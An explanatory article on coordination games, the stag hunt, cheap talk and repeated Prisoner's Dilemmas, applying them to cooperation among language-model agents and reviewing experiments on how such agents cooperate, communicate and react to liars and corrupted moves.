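# Coordination games and trust-building protocols for moving AI agents from competition to cooperation

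## Games, equilibrium and the two ways cooperation fails

Game theory is the study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Much of it concerns why parties who would all gain by working together often fail to, and what would let them succeed. One branch of this work covers coordination games, in which each party wants to match what the others do. Trust-building protocols are procedures that let wary parties move towards cooperation without risking much at any one point, for example by starting at low stakes. Economists, biologists and political scientists developed these ideas for people, firms, animals and states, but they also apply to language-model agents. These are large language models that choose actions in an environment, for instance by negotiating or trading for one user with agents that serve somebody else.

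### One game, worked through

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard small example, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents the payoffs below. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

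| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives the other player 2. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two prisoners, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other, but the same payoffs can arise without crime or ill will. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and does not care about the other town. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units; if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from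 each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives the payoffs in the table above.

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives Row 1 point more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Weak dominance requires only that an action is never worse and sometimes better. Column faces the same comparison, so if both players reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Games with this structure are called social dilemmas: each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

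Many games have no dominant action. For those, theorists turn to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players cooperate, either gains a point by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player gains a point by switching. If both defect, a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, which makes it stable but not necessarily good. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who are usually credited with discovering the game, doubted that such equilibria were natural solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, and the colleagues did not always defect. John Nash replied that the result was little evidence of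 how it would be rational to play the game once.

When players move in several stages, Nash equilibrium allows plans that rest on empty threats. Suppose the game in the table above is followed by a second stage in which each player, having seen both moves, may give up 1 point to take 2 from the other. If both adopt the plan "cooperate, and fine the other if it defected", a player who defects gets 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2. Neither gains by deviating, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets 2. But if Row did defect, Column would have 0 points, and imposing the fine would take it to −1 with no benefit, because the game is about to end. A self-interested Column would not impose the fine, and Row, foreseeing this, would defect. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every position the game could reach,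 including those that never arise in actual play. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the two-stage game, neither player would ever impose a fine, and both defect.

### When the obstacle is doubt

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can find its dominant action from its own payoffs, without predicting what the other player will do. This is no longer true if the players sign up with an arbitrator who fines a lone defector 1.5 points, which changes only one of each player's payoffs. The arbitrator keeps the fine and hears complaints only from a party that has itself cooperated.

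| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation (2 against 1.5), while defection remains the best reply to defection (1 against 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. This is a coordination game, specifically a stag hunt, in which the better equilibrium is also the riskier one. If Row believes that Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting has one of 1.5*p* + (1 − *p*), so Row should cooperate only if *p* is above two thirds. Neither player wants to exploit the other, but both may still defect because each fears that the other will.

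The two failures differ in what a player would do if it were certain that the other would cooperate. If it would still defect, its incentives are the obstacle, whereas a player that would cooperate is held back by doubt about what the other will do.

Players can be unsure what the other will do for more than one reason. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two researchers choosing what to work on. One prefers a particular problem no matter what the other does. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work together, but does not know about this preference and may guess wrong, which leaves both worse off. Information about preferences removes this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty in the stag hunt, where both players can know all the payoffs and still not know which equilibrium the other is aiming for.

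Because the obstacles to cooperation differ, so do the remedies. Moving in turn solves the stag hunt. If Row cooperates first, Column sees this and gets 2 by cooperating but only 1.5 by defecting, so Row can safely begin. Moving in turn doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because once Row has cooperated, Column gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Row expects this and doesn't cooperate first. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens second expects no help in return for helping first, and both lose their harvests. Cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, can help with doubt in the stag hunt, but as Tewolde and colleagues note, defection stays dominant in a social dilemma however much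 the players talk beforehand.

Removing the incentive to defect can also leave the doubt in place, as happened with the arbitrator's fine. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) claims that in the real world all the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games (another name for stag hunts), where coordination is difficult. "All" is probably too strong, since some contracts make cooperation dominant outright, but even then players must first agree on a contract. Tewolde and colleagues had their agents vote on proposals because offering several similar contracts at once would have created a severe coordination problem. Repeated play also makes coordination difficult because, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, it allows so many equilibria that players have to work out which one they are in.

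### What counts as trust

In games like these, an agent trusts another when it chooses an action that would leave it worse off than the safe action if the other defected, because it expects the other not to defect. This definition doesn't require warmth or loyalty, so it suits software agents.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, expecting the other player to cooperate is no reason to cooperate, since defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 3. Trust matters in coordination games, repeated games, and games in which one party moves first, because the expectation of cooperation changes which move is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when the players of a dilemma move in turn, "trusting" describes only the first mover's cooperation. The second mover can at most show that it deserved the trust.

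Three cases test the definition. The first is an enforced contract under which a lone defector pays the 1.5-point fine to the partner who cooperated, rather than to an arbitrator. If Column cooperates, Row now gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation therefore dominates, and Column's defection can no longer leave Row with less than defecting would have earned. Row is trusting whoever enforces the contract rather than Column, because Row gets 0 if Column defects and the payment never arrives.

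An agent may also face a copy of itself. If the copy is exact and certain to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2 points, and mutual defection, which gives each 1, so mutual cooperation is better. Suppose instead that the partner matches the agent's choice with probability *q*. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the partner's will value cooperating at 2*q* and defecting at *q* + 3(1 − *q*), and will cooperate when *q* is above three quarters. The opposing argument is that the agent's choice does not cause the partner's, so defecting still gains a point whatever the partner does. Philosophers have argued over this for decades without settling it. On the definition above, cooperating with an exact replica involves no trust, because the replica cannot defect when the agent cooperates. Cooperating with a near-copy that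 matches nine times in ten does involve trust, although the expectation rests on similarity rather than on the partner's incentives or record. This situation is a curiosity for people but may be common for software, since, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, different people may run copies or near-copies of the same agent.

In the last case, the partner has no reason to cheat. In the stag hunt above, Column would lose half a point by defecting on a cooperator, but Row still takes a risk by cooperating, because Column may defect out of doubt about Row. Row's cooperation therefore involves trust, apparently in Column's estimate of Row. The researcher in the example from Dafoe and colleagues has an easier choice, once they know that their colleague prefers one problem regardless. Many people would call that reliance and keep the word trust for something more personal. It still meets the definition,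 because a wrong choice brings a loss and the choice depends on an expectation. The definition therefore does not distinguish an honest partner from one whose interests happen to favor cooperation, and that difference matters to a designer as soon as the interests change.

### What a designer can change

Someone who wants agents to cooperate can change the payoffs, what the agents believe about one another, or the agents themselves. Fines and side payments change payoffs, and so does the prospect of future rounds in which an agent will be worse off for defecting today. Messages and track records change beliefs, while training and instructions change the agents. In strict game theory, changing an agent counts as changing the payoffs, because payoffs by convention include everything a player cares about. In practice, though, different parties often control the payoffs and the agents. For example,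 a marketplace can set its own rules but usually cannot retrain its customers' agents.

Changing the agents seems to be the most direct route to cooperation, but it can leave them open to exploitation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that values its partner's points at more than half its own will cooperate whatever the partner does, because cooperating lowers its own score by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A selfish partner can then defect and get 3 points while the cooperator gets 0, which gives the cooperator's user a strong reason to switch to a more selfish agent. Tewolde and colleagues raise a related objection that prompting or fine-tuning models to be cooperative works only if users or developers choose to do it, while training that rewards individual success in one-shot dilemmas tends to push agents towards defection. In their tests, recent models consistently defected in such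 dilemmas.

Cooperation can also fail when agents care almost entirely about the right thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower choice sets the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it picked the lower level or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. If both pick 6, each gets 8, but an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to pick 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. With more quality levels, the bonus can be arbitrarily small relative to the range, and the collapse still happens.

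Tewolde and colleagues therefore concentrate on changes to the game that keep every original action available and add no outside payoffs. These changes can support cooperation among entirely selfish agents, but they require someone to keep the records, run the repeated encounters or enforce the contract. Agents that meet on the open internet may have no one to do this.

### Cooperative AI as a field

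Researchers have set programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma since Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. But machine learning's famous multi-agent results came in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort papers roughly by the type of game they studied. Work on pure conflict drew around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations made by machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, against 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. The paper proposed cooperative AI as a field that would study how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. The Centre for the Governance of AI, Dafoe's institution at the time, credits the paper with the creation of a $15 million foundation for such work. In 2023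 Conitzer and Oesterheld argued that game theory needed new foundations to study cooperation between AI agents, because these agents can do things that its usual subjects cannot, such as meeting their own copies or reading a rival's source code.

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish AI alignment, the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants, from cooperative AI, which is mainly about "horizontal" problems between several principals whose wishes all count. In the first table, a single owner of both agents would add up the payoffs, find 4 points for mutual cooperation against 3 or 2 for anything else, and instruct both to cooperate. Two separate owners have no shared total to maximise. If each of the charitable funds had an AI manager that did precisely what its fund wanted, the managers would pay for street cleaning in both towns and spend nothing on the climate.

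## The stag hunt and what talk can do

Doubling every payoff in the arbitrator's game gives the usual textbook form of the stag hunt. The name comes from a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but each could leave to chase a passing hare. With two hunters, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
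|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hare is worth less when both hunt it, as if they were competing for the same few animals. If Column hunts stag with probability *p*, stag is worth 4*p* to Row and hare is worth 2 + *p*, so *p* must again be above 2/3 for stag to be the better choice. At exactly 2/3, both actions are worth 8/3 points, which creates a third Nash equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 2/3. This equilibrium is fragile because a hunter who thinks the other is even slightly more likely than that to hunt stag will always choose stag, and one who thinks it slightly less likely will always choose hare.

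### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out two ways of ranking such equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Each player gets 4 when both hunt stag and 2 when both hunt hare, so the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant.

Risk dominance compares how much the players would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A hunter who switches alone from stag to hare falls from 4 to 3, a loss of 1, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who switches alone from hare to stag falls from 2 to 0, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Hare is risk-dominant because its product is larger. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the one with the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely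 to choose either action. Here, stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hare 2.5.

The same losses give the threshold for *p*, which is the loss from leaving the hare equilibrium divided by the sum of the two losses, or 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. A designer can therefore move the threshold by changing the payoffs. In the arbitrator's game, a fine of *f* points on a lone defector makes cooperation worthwhile when *p* is above 1/*f*. A fine of 1.5 points gives the same threshold of 2/3, and a fine of 3 lowers it to 1/3. Any fine above 1 point turns the dilemma into a stag hunt, but only a fine above 2 makes cooperation risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

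Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players should follow payoff dominance when it conflicts with risk dominance. Harsanyi later favoured risk dominance instead.

### Larger groups

Experiments with language-model agents have mostly used more than two players. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a four-player version in which everyone gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0. A player who hunts hare always gets 3.

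An agent that hunts stag succeeds only if all three others do the same. If each does so independently with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 10*p*³, which exceeds the 3 from hunting hare only when *p* is above about 0.67. With two hunters and the same payoffs, *p* would need to exceed only 0.3. Stag is a much worse bet in the larger group because the three others' probabilities multiply, and 0.67³ is about 0.3.

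The figure of 0.67 assumes that the others decide independently. If they are copies that will all choose the same way, the agent needs only a 0.3 chance that they choose stag. Groups of similar agents may therefore cooperate more easily than mixed groups, even if all the agents are equally kind.

### Why noise favours hare in the long run

Suppose eleven agents repeatedly play the two-player stag hunt, each against all ten others. In each round, every agent chooses the action that would have done best against the others' last moves. If all of them hunt stag, none has a reason to change. Now suppose agents occasionally choose the other action by accident.

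If four of the eleven agents slip to hare at once, each remaining stag hunter sees only six of its ten opponents hunting stag. That is less than two thirds, so the remaining stag hunters switch to hare, and within two rounds the whole group hunts hare. Moving the group from hare to stag takes eight agents slipping at once. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of slipping in each round, four or more slip to hare about once in 300,000 rounds. Eight or more slipping to stag is about 200 million times rarer.

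In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob proved the general result that, as slips become rarer, a population of this kind spends almost all of its time over the very long run in the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if it began in the better one. As the example shows, the shift can take so long that a group that starts with stag may keep hunting it for as long as anyone cares about. But copies of one model share their mistakes, so they may slip together, and the estimate of 300,000 rounds would then be far too high.

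### When to believe a promise

If hunters avoid the stag because they doubt each other, telling each other their plans should help. Joseph Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) explains how cheap talk can help players settle on an equilibrium. Suppose Column says "I will hunt stag". If Row believes this, Row hunts stag, and Column then has a reason to keep its word, because it gets 4 by doing so and 3 by breaking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who promises to cooperate does better by defecting, even if the other player believes the promise. Sellers who agree on a price by message can undercut it for the same reason.

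Robert Aumann objected in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that Row learns nothing from hearing Column say "I will hunt stag", because Column would say it whatever it meant to do. Even a Column that has already decided to hunt hare wants Row to hunt stag, since it then gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if Row hunted hare.

Suppose Row thinks Column is equally likely to plan on hunting stag or hare, and every Column who plans to hunt stag says so. If every Column who plans to hunt hare also says "stag", Row's estimate stays at 1/2 and Row should hunt hare. If only half of them lie, two thirds of the Columns who say "stag" plan to hunt it, which is Row's threshold for hunting stag. So the message helps only if fewer than half of the would-be hare hunters lie.

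Farrell's argument applies to a speaker that chooses its move after seeing whether the other player believes it, while Aumann's applies to one that has already chosen. Which is more realistic depends partly on how much the speaker trusts the other player, because a Column that doubts Row will want to keep the option of hunting hare while urging Row to hunt stag.

The objection also depends on the payoffs. If a lone hare hunter got 1 instead of 3, a Column planning to hunt hare would want Row to hunt hare too, and would have a reason to say so. If hunting hare yielded 2 whatever Row did, Column would not care what Row did and would gain nothing by lying.

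### One word among four agents

Madmoun and Lahlou had four models play their four-player game: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They told each agent in the prompt that its only objective was to maximise its own score. The agents chose without communicating in one condition, while in the other each first broadcast a single word of its choice to the group.

Agents cooperated 0% of the time in silence and 96.7% of the time with talk. Groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family, cooperated 52.2% of the time in silence and 100% with talk. The word "stag" accounted for 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, apparently because these words do not name an action.

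Talk did not change the payoffs, so the obstacle in this game was doubt about whether the others would hunt stag. But this was a three-round pilot study, and its payoffs are unusually favorable to talk. An agent that hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Aumann's objection therefore does not apply here, and the result is weak evidence about games in which agents gain by lying.

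The same models also played a public goods game, in which an agent can gain by lying. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the four agents, so an agent got back only 0.4 of each token it contributed. After seeing the contributions, an agent could punish another by spending 1 token to take 3 from it. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but it lowered the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Contributions add to the group's total, so the loss presumably came from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

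With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100%. Madmoun and Lahlou call this the high-stakes setting, but it also removes the dilemma. The pot is multiplied by 4 and split among four players, so each token a player contributes returns one token to that player, and free-riding gains nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview contributed nothing in this version without talk and everything with it. Perhaps they treated it as the familiar dilemma without working out the payoffs. The reported payoffs for this version call for some caution, because ten rounds of full contributions without punishment should pay 800 tokens each under the published rules, but the reported average with talk is 480.

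Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to teach cooperation through a curriculum. Agents played short Prisoner's Dilemmas and a short public goods game before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a brief lesson from the results, and the experimenters added it to the agents' prompts without changing the models' weights. Agents that went through the full curriculum averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game. That was 27.4% less than the 211.7 averaged by agents that played only that game, and also less than the 200 each agent would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished.

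The lessons seem to have made matters worse by teaching agents to expect betrayal. One lesson, drawn from three-round games, was to defect from the first round, and agents applied it in a longer game where cooperation had more chance of lasting. When the experimenters kept the sequence of games but replaced the lessons with bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully", the average rose to 251.1. The final game gives agents a reason to free-ride in any case, but its rules were the same with either kind of lesson, so they can't explain the difference.

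### Liars and hidden messages

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) added a liar to the same four-player stag hunt. "Byzantine" is a computer-science term for a participant that behaves arbitrarily or maliciously. The liar was a simple program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. Each condition had 20 groups, and each group played five rounds. Even without a liar, cooperation was a little less reliable than in the earlier study. The original four models chose stag 89% of the time, and all four did so together in 77% of rounds.

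One liar makes a successful stag hunt impossible under the rules, so the group's success rate was 0% whatever the other agents chose. Those agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Mixtral and DeepSeek mostly switched to hare for good once the liar had betrayed them, and averaged 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama mostly kept choosing stag and averaged 0.45. In one final round, Qwen noted in its written reasoning that a player had hunted hare every time, but took the repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust.

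Continuing to hunt stag made more sense against a liar that hunted hare only half the time. If the three other agents had all done so, they would have averaged 5 points a round, well above the safe 3. Each should hunt stag if it expects each of the other two to do so with probability above about 0.77. In the experiment, the share of stag choices fell from 97% in the first round to 48% in the fifth, and the agents averaged only 2.37 points. Cooperating would have earned them more despite the liar, but they gave it up, largely because they could not count on one another.

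The agent that lied half the time averaged 2.64 points. El Mir and colleagues describe this as an 11% premium over its victims, but the agent could have had 3 points by hunting hare every time. Since it did not benefit from lying, the experiment tests sabotage and leaves open how agents would handle a selfish liar of the kind Aumann had in mind.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see, this time with no liar. In a ring arrangement, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, the outer agents saw only the central agent's messages. When the prompt mentioned these limits, all four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds in the ring and in none in the star. When it didn't, they all did so in 100% of rounds in the ring and 80% in the star. El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation falls because agents reason about what they cannot see, not because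 they lack the information.

The prompts that disclosed the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, followed by the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The prompts that did not disclose the limits omitted the number of players as well. When every agent saw every message, all four hunted stag in 70% of rounds with the disclosing prompts and 100% with the others. Part of the gap therefore comes from wording that invites doubt. The payoffs were identical throughout, so doubt was the obstacle, but the experiment cannot separate doubt about hidden messages from doubt suggested by the prompt.

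### When moves go wrong

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) altered both agents' moves and the record of those moves. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Groups of agents running the same model moved in turn, and each agent saw the recorded moves of those before it. In the main setting, a group of five succeeded if at least three hunted stag. The payoff for stag was 4 on success and 0 on failure, and the payoff for hare was always 2. For stag to be the better choice, an agent moving first would need to expect each of the others to hunt stag with a probability of only about 0.39, far lower than if all five had to hunt it.

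The experimenters secretly picked some agents and inverted their moves, turning stag into hare and hare into stag, before the next agent saw them. The inverted moves also determined the payoffs, so later agents saw the moves that counted, though not the ones their partners had chosen. The set-up is therefore closer to the slips in the long-run model than to a lie, except that the same agents slipped every time.

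When the game inverted the moves of one agent in five, groups succeeded in 97% of rounds. When it inverted four in five, they succeeded in 12%. Most of that drop came from the inversion itself, because flipping four of five stag choices leaves a single stag hunter. Had the game carried out the moves as the agents chose them, 78% of rounds would still have succeeded, so the agents' willingness to hunt stag fell much less than their success rate.

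They were arguably too willing to choose stag. When four in five moves were inverted, the agents whose moves went through unaltered averaged 1.44 points a turn, though hare guaranteed 2. When the share of stag among earlier recorded moves was 10 percentage points higher, the next agent was about 5 percentage points more likely to choose stag, which suggests that doubt affected the agents' choices. But the prompt told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium, so the experiment provides little evidence about what selfish agents would do. It also had no uncorrupted groups of five for comparison.

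### Watching without talking

Agents can also learn about one another by watching. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, play six games for 20 rounds each. The agents could not send messages. By default, they saw only their own history and a summary of the group's last result. The experimenters added links that each let one agent see another's past actions. The number of links ranged from zero to 90, enough for every agent to see the past actions of all the others.

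Their stag hunt paid each agent 20 for hunting stag if all ten joined and 0 if any did not, while hunting hare always paid 12. Assuming independent choices, an agent would need to expect each of the others to hunt stag with probability of about 0.94 for joining to be worthwhile. The group still did fairly well with no links between agents, earning a total of 2,082, with later rounds counting for slightly less. Always hunting hare would have earned about 1,540, and succeeding at stag every round about 2,570. Full observation raised the total to 2,408, but the payoff showed no statistically significant trend as links increased. Doubt about the others was a weaker obstacle here than among Madmoun and Lahlou's silent agents, possibly because the ten were copies of one another. The prompt also told them how much better everyone would do by coordinating on stag.

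More observation lowered the group's total in the public goods game, from 9,299 with no observation links to 5,514 with all 90. Agents had a reason to free-ride, because each token returned 0.5 to the agent that gave it and 5 to the group. Ilami and Heydari attribute the drop to imitation, saying that agents gave less when they saw others giving little. More observation also lowered welfare in a public goods game with a threshold and in a game where agents had to avoid crowding into the same bar. It raised welfare in a number-guessing game and an exploration game.

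The pattern fits the distinction between doubt and incentives. Seeing past moves can help agents that want to match one another, or at least does no harm, but when agents gain by giving less than the others, it can show them that the others are already giving less. The agents could also have imitated generous ones, so the direction of the effect may depend on the model, and this experiment used only one. The agents also could not punish individual free-riders, which limited how they could use a record of each one's behaviour.

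### Differences between models

The broadest comparison, Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, covers almost 827,000 decisions by 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The games include the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, and a riskier version with payoffs 5, 0, 4 and 3, where stag is the better choice only if the other player chooses it with a probability above 3/4.

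The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and Affonso treats this narrow range as evidence that they coordinate about equally well. But the measure counts rounds in which both players made the same choice, so two agents that always hunted hare would get a perfect score. It also averages over six games, including matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. Similar scores therefore do not show that the models were equally good at reaching the better equilibrium, or that doubt held them back equally often. Affonso's stag hunts are the only ones in the five studies in which a hare hunter gains when its partner hunts stag. The agents played them without messages, so none of the five studies tests Aumann's objection.

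Models differed far more in the ten cooperation games, most of which were Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%, but they faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of sixteen mostly cheaper models that played one another as well as fixed strategies, while Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing. Among the sixteen, cooperation still ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These models faced the same payoffs and the same kinds of opponent, so the gap must come from how they responded.

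A newer model could be more or less cooperative than its predecessor. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 56.8% in version 3. A user who upgrades an agent may therefore unintentionally change how it treats its partners.

Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. In the last round of a dilemma, no later rounds can be affected, so defection is the better choice whatever the partner does. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds and in none in the tenth, so its cooperation evidently depended on there being more rounds to come. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may simply not have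 reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

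## Repetition and reputation

A known last round undermines cooperation in every round before it. Two selfish players who know they will play ten rounds both defect in the tenth. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they both defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To avoid this, theorists usually assume that another round follows each one with a fixed continuation probability, δ. At δ = 0.8, a pair plays 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average, and in every round the players can expect four more.

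### How much future is enough

Suppose Column plays tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous one. The payoffs are those of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. If Row always cooperates, it gets 2 in every round, an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). If Row always defects, it gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

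2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

Defecting only now and then doesn't help Row either. Each time Row cooperates, it gives up 1 point now and gains 2 in the next round, if there is one, because Column will then cooperate instead of defecting. When δ is at least 1/2, the expected gain of 2δ is at least as large as the point Row gives up, whatever Row does in other rounds.

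Two tit-for-tat players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, but a player can sometimes do better by not carrying out its threat to retaliate. Suppose Column defects once by mistake at δ = 0.8. If Row retaliates, Column retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between 3 and 0 points. Row can expect about 8.3 points from then on, but it would get 10 by overlooking the mistake. The grim trigger strategy avoids this problem. It cooperates until either player defects, then defects for ever. Once both are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. Two grim-trigger players are in a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, but a single mistake ends their cooperation permanently.

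### The repeated dilemma as a stag hunt

Tit-for-tat is a good reply to itself, but a player facing constant defection does best by always defecting too. At δ = 0.8, a player who chooses one of these two strategies for the whole relationship has the following expected totals.

| | Column plays tit-for-tat | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays tit-for-tat** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Row always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

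This is a stag hunt. If Row believes that Column plays tit-for-tat with probability *p*, tit-for-tat is worth 4 + 6*p* to Row and constant defection is worth 5 + 2*p*, so Row should cooperate when *p* is above 1/4. At δ = 0.6, the four payoffs fall to 5, 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and *p* must be above 2/3. In general, *p* must be above (1 − δ)/δ. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 1/2, but it is risk-dominant only when δ is above 2/3. Between these two values, players who are very unsure of each other will probably defect, even though δ is high enough to support cooperation.

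Talk can help players cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because the repeated game is a stag hunt, but it cannot help in a single round. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas at δ = 0.8, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against one another. Each player earned 30 for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 37 and the other player 0. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat does better than constant defection when the chance that the partner also plays tit-for-tat is above about 0.27. People who could not exchange messages with GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds. One free-form chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%.

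Aumann's objection applies here, because a player who plans to defect gains if its partner believes a promise to cooperate. In the table above, that player would earn 7 points instead of 5. Participants nevertheless kept almost all their promises to cooperate, but they carried out only about half of their threats when the partner defected.

### The folk theorem

Repeated play can sustain many outcomes besides full cooperation. Roughly, the folk theorem says that if δ is high enough, players can sustain in equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than it could secure for itself. In the standard table, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of it in which any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium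 of the one-round game can arise in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, if δ is high enough.

This result is encouraging for designers, but it also covers bad and lopsided outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues note that constant defection by everyone remains an equilibrium however high δ is. Exploitation can also be stable. At δ = 0.9, for example, Row may cooperate in every round while Column defects in every third, with both switching to permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. Row averages 4/3 points a round and Column 7/3. Row would prefer full cooperation, but if it deviates, it will soon get only 1 point a round.

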